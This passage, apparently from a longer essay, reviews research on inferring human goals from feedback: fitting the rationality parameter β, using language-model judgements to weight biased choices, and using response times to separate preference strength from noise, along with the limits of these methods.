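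The paper estimates β by giving people known goals. In its simulations, each person gave feedback five times for each of four known goals. The learner picked the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to interpret five pieces of feedback about an unknown goal. When the people were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β.

The paper then tested simulated people with biases that the learner's model left out. Fitting β reduced the damage from short-sightedness and from caring only about the best moment, but didn't help with optimism. For optimists, the best β varied widely between goals, so a value fitted to known goals worked poorly for inferring unknown ones. For very short-sighted people, β was stable and the rule fitted their behaviour closely. But many different rewards fitted that behaviour about equally well, so a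 good fit didn't show that the learner had found the right goal.

β also affects which questions are worth asking. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of trajectories, so one might expect it to be more informative than a comparison. That is true when β is high. When β is low, a demonstration is often close to a random trajectory that reveals little, whereas the learner can choose two options that differ in the respect it cares about.

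In the paper's test with human feedback, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. The results agree with the simulations, but seven people in a simple grid world are weak evidence about feedback in general.

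The paper advises designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. Its simulations support this advice, but one of its proofs is wrong. The proof is meant to show that if a person never makes a mistake, her true rewards fit her choices at least as well as any others, whatever β the learner assumes. A driver who always takes A is a counterexample, because rewards of 10, 0 and 0 make her choices more probable than her true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 do. A better argument for a low β is that a high β makes even a small mistake very improbable under the person's true rewards, so a single mistake counts heavily against them. If the driver once takes B, which is worse than A by 1, the probability of that choice is 0.26 at β = 1 but only 0.000045 at β = 10.

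### Where the judgement about bias comes from

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison, using a language model's estimate D of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. That judgement has to come from something other than the choices, and their method uses two sources for it.

One source is the language model's own classification of what counts as a bias. The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking to judge 205 questions covering eight biases, and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct to judge a set of 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, though they excluded stereotyping from the larger set. The other source is a collection of examples with known right answers. The researchers used such examples to set k and θ, which control how β falls as D rises, and to check the smaller model's judgements on 20 examples of each bias. Where that model tended to mistake the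 unbiased answer for the biased one, they reversed its judgements.

That reversal distinguishes a pair from its opposite, one bias at a time, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't do. Twenty labelled examples are enough because the two possibilities differ so much.

A judge whose direction is right doesn't have to be very accurate. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, the correct answer outweighs three times as many biased labels if D averages below about 0.39 for correct choices and above 0.61 for biased ones, provided the estimates don't vary much. At five biased labels to one correct label, the most extreme ratio Horter and colleagues tried, the thresholds are 0.34 and 0.66. If the judge's direction is wrong, the same formula amplifies the bias.

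The method suits questions like the one about Linda the bank teller, where probability theory determines the answer and we can safely assume that people want to be right. It is less clear where the labelled examples would come from for a question like which of two poems is better, because a reader who prefers the shorter poem may be lazy or may like short poems.

### Evidence beyond choices

Response times are a further source of evidence. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that they take almost no extra effort to collect and that psychologists have found a strong link between how quickly people choose and how strongly they prefer one option. It also reports that in earlier work, learners that combined response times with choices needed substantially less data than learners that used choices alone.

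A standard model in psychology explains how times could separate β from the size of a reward. A person gathers noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed v, and she chooses when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold a. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the probability of choosing the better option and the average time taken are:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

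T = (a/v) tanh(av)

The first formula is the Boltzmann rule, with v as the difference in reward and 2a as β. Suppose two drivers both take A over B 73% of the time. The first has v = 1 and a = 0.5, and decides in 0.23 seconds on average. The second has v = 0.25 and a = 2, and takes 3.7 seconds on average. Their choices alone can't distinguish them, but their decision times show that the first has a strong preference and decides hastily, while the second has a weak preference and decides carefully.

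This works only because the model assumes the same noise level for both drivers. If the slower driver's noise, drift and threshold were all four times as large, her choices and response times would stay the same, but her preference would be as strong as the other driver's. Response times also vary because people read at different speeds and some get distracted more often. *ResponseRank* (2025) criticises methods that assume one known formula links response time to strength of preference for everyone.

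Response times help even less when the error comes from a false belief. A driver who thinks that A and B are shut will choose C immediately. An observer who takes her speed as a sign of strong preference will become still more confident that she likes C.

Tasks with known rewards can reveal people's beliefs more directly, as in the method that learned how people misunderstood a game's controls. But this works only if the person adopts the goal she is given and makes the same errors when she pursues her own goals. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* acknowledges that people may not adopt the assigned goal, and its simulated optimists illustrate how their errors may differ between goals.

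An observer can also vary how hard the problem is. But as with the two stars in the maze, he can infer her goal from this only if he assumes that people choose better when a problem is easier.

Learning the pattern of errors from data doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's rewards and their way of choosing in two separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

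Looking at how an agent reasons could provide information that its choices cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he holds it. Her call has two possible explanations. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have judged his hand from his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and a human brain has no such labels to start from.

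A simpler test is for the observer to tell our driver that A and B are open and see what she does the next evening. If she switches to A, he will conclude that she had been mistaken about the roads. But a perverse driver who had wanted C all along would also have switched if she had just learned of a better way to avoid C. The observer rules out this possibility only because he assumes that people use what they learn to get what they want.
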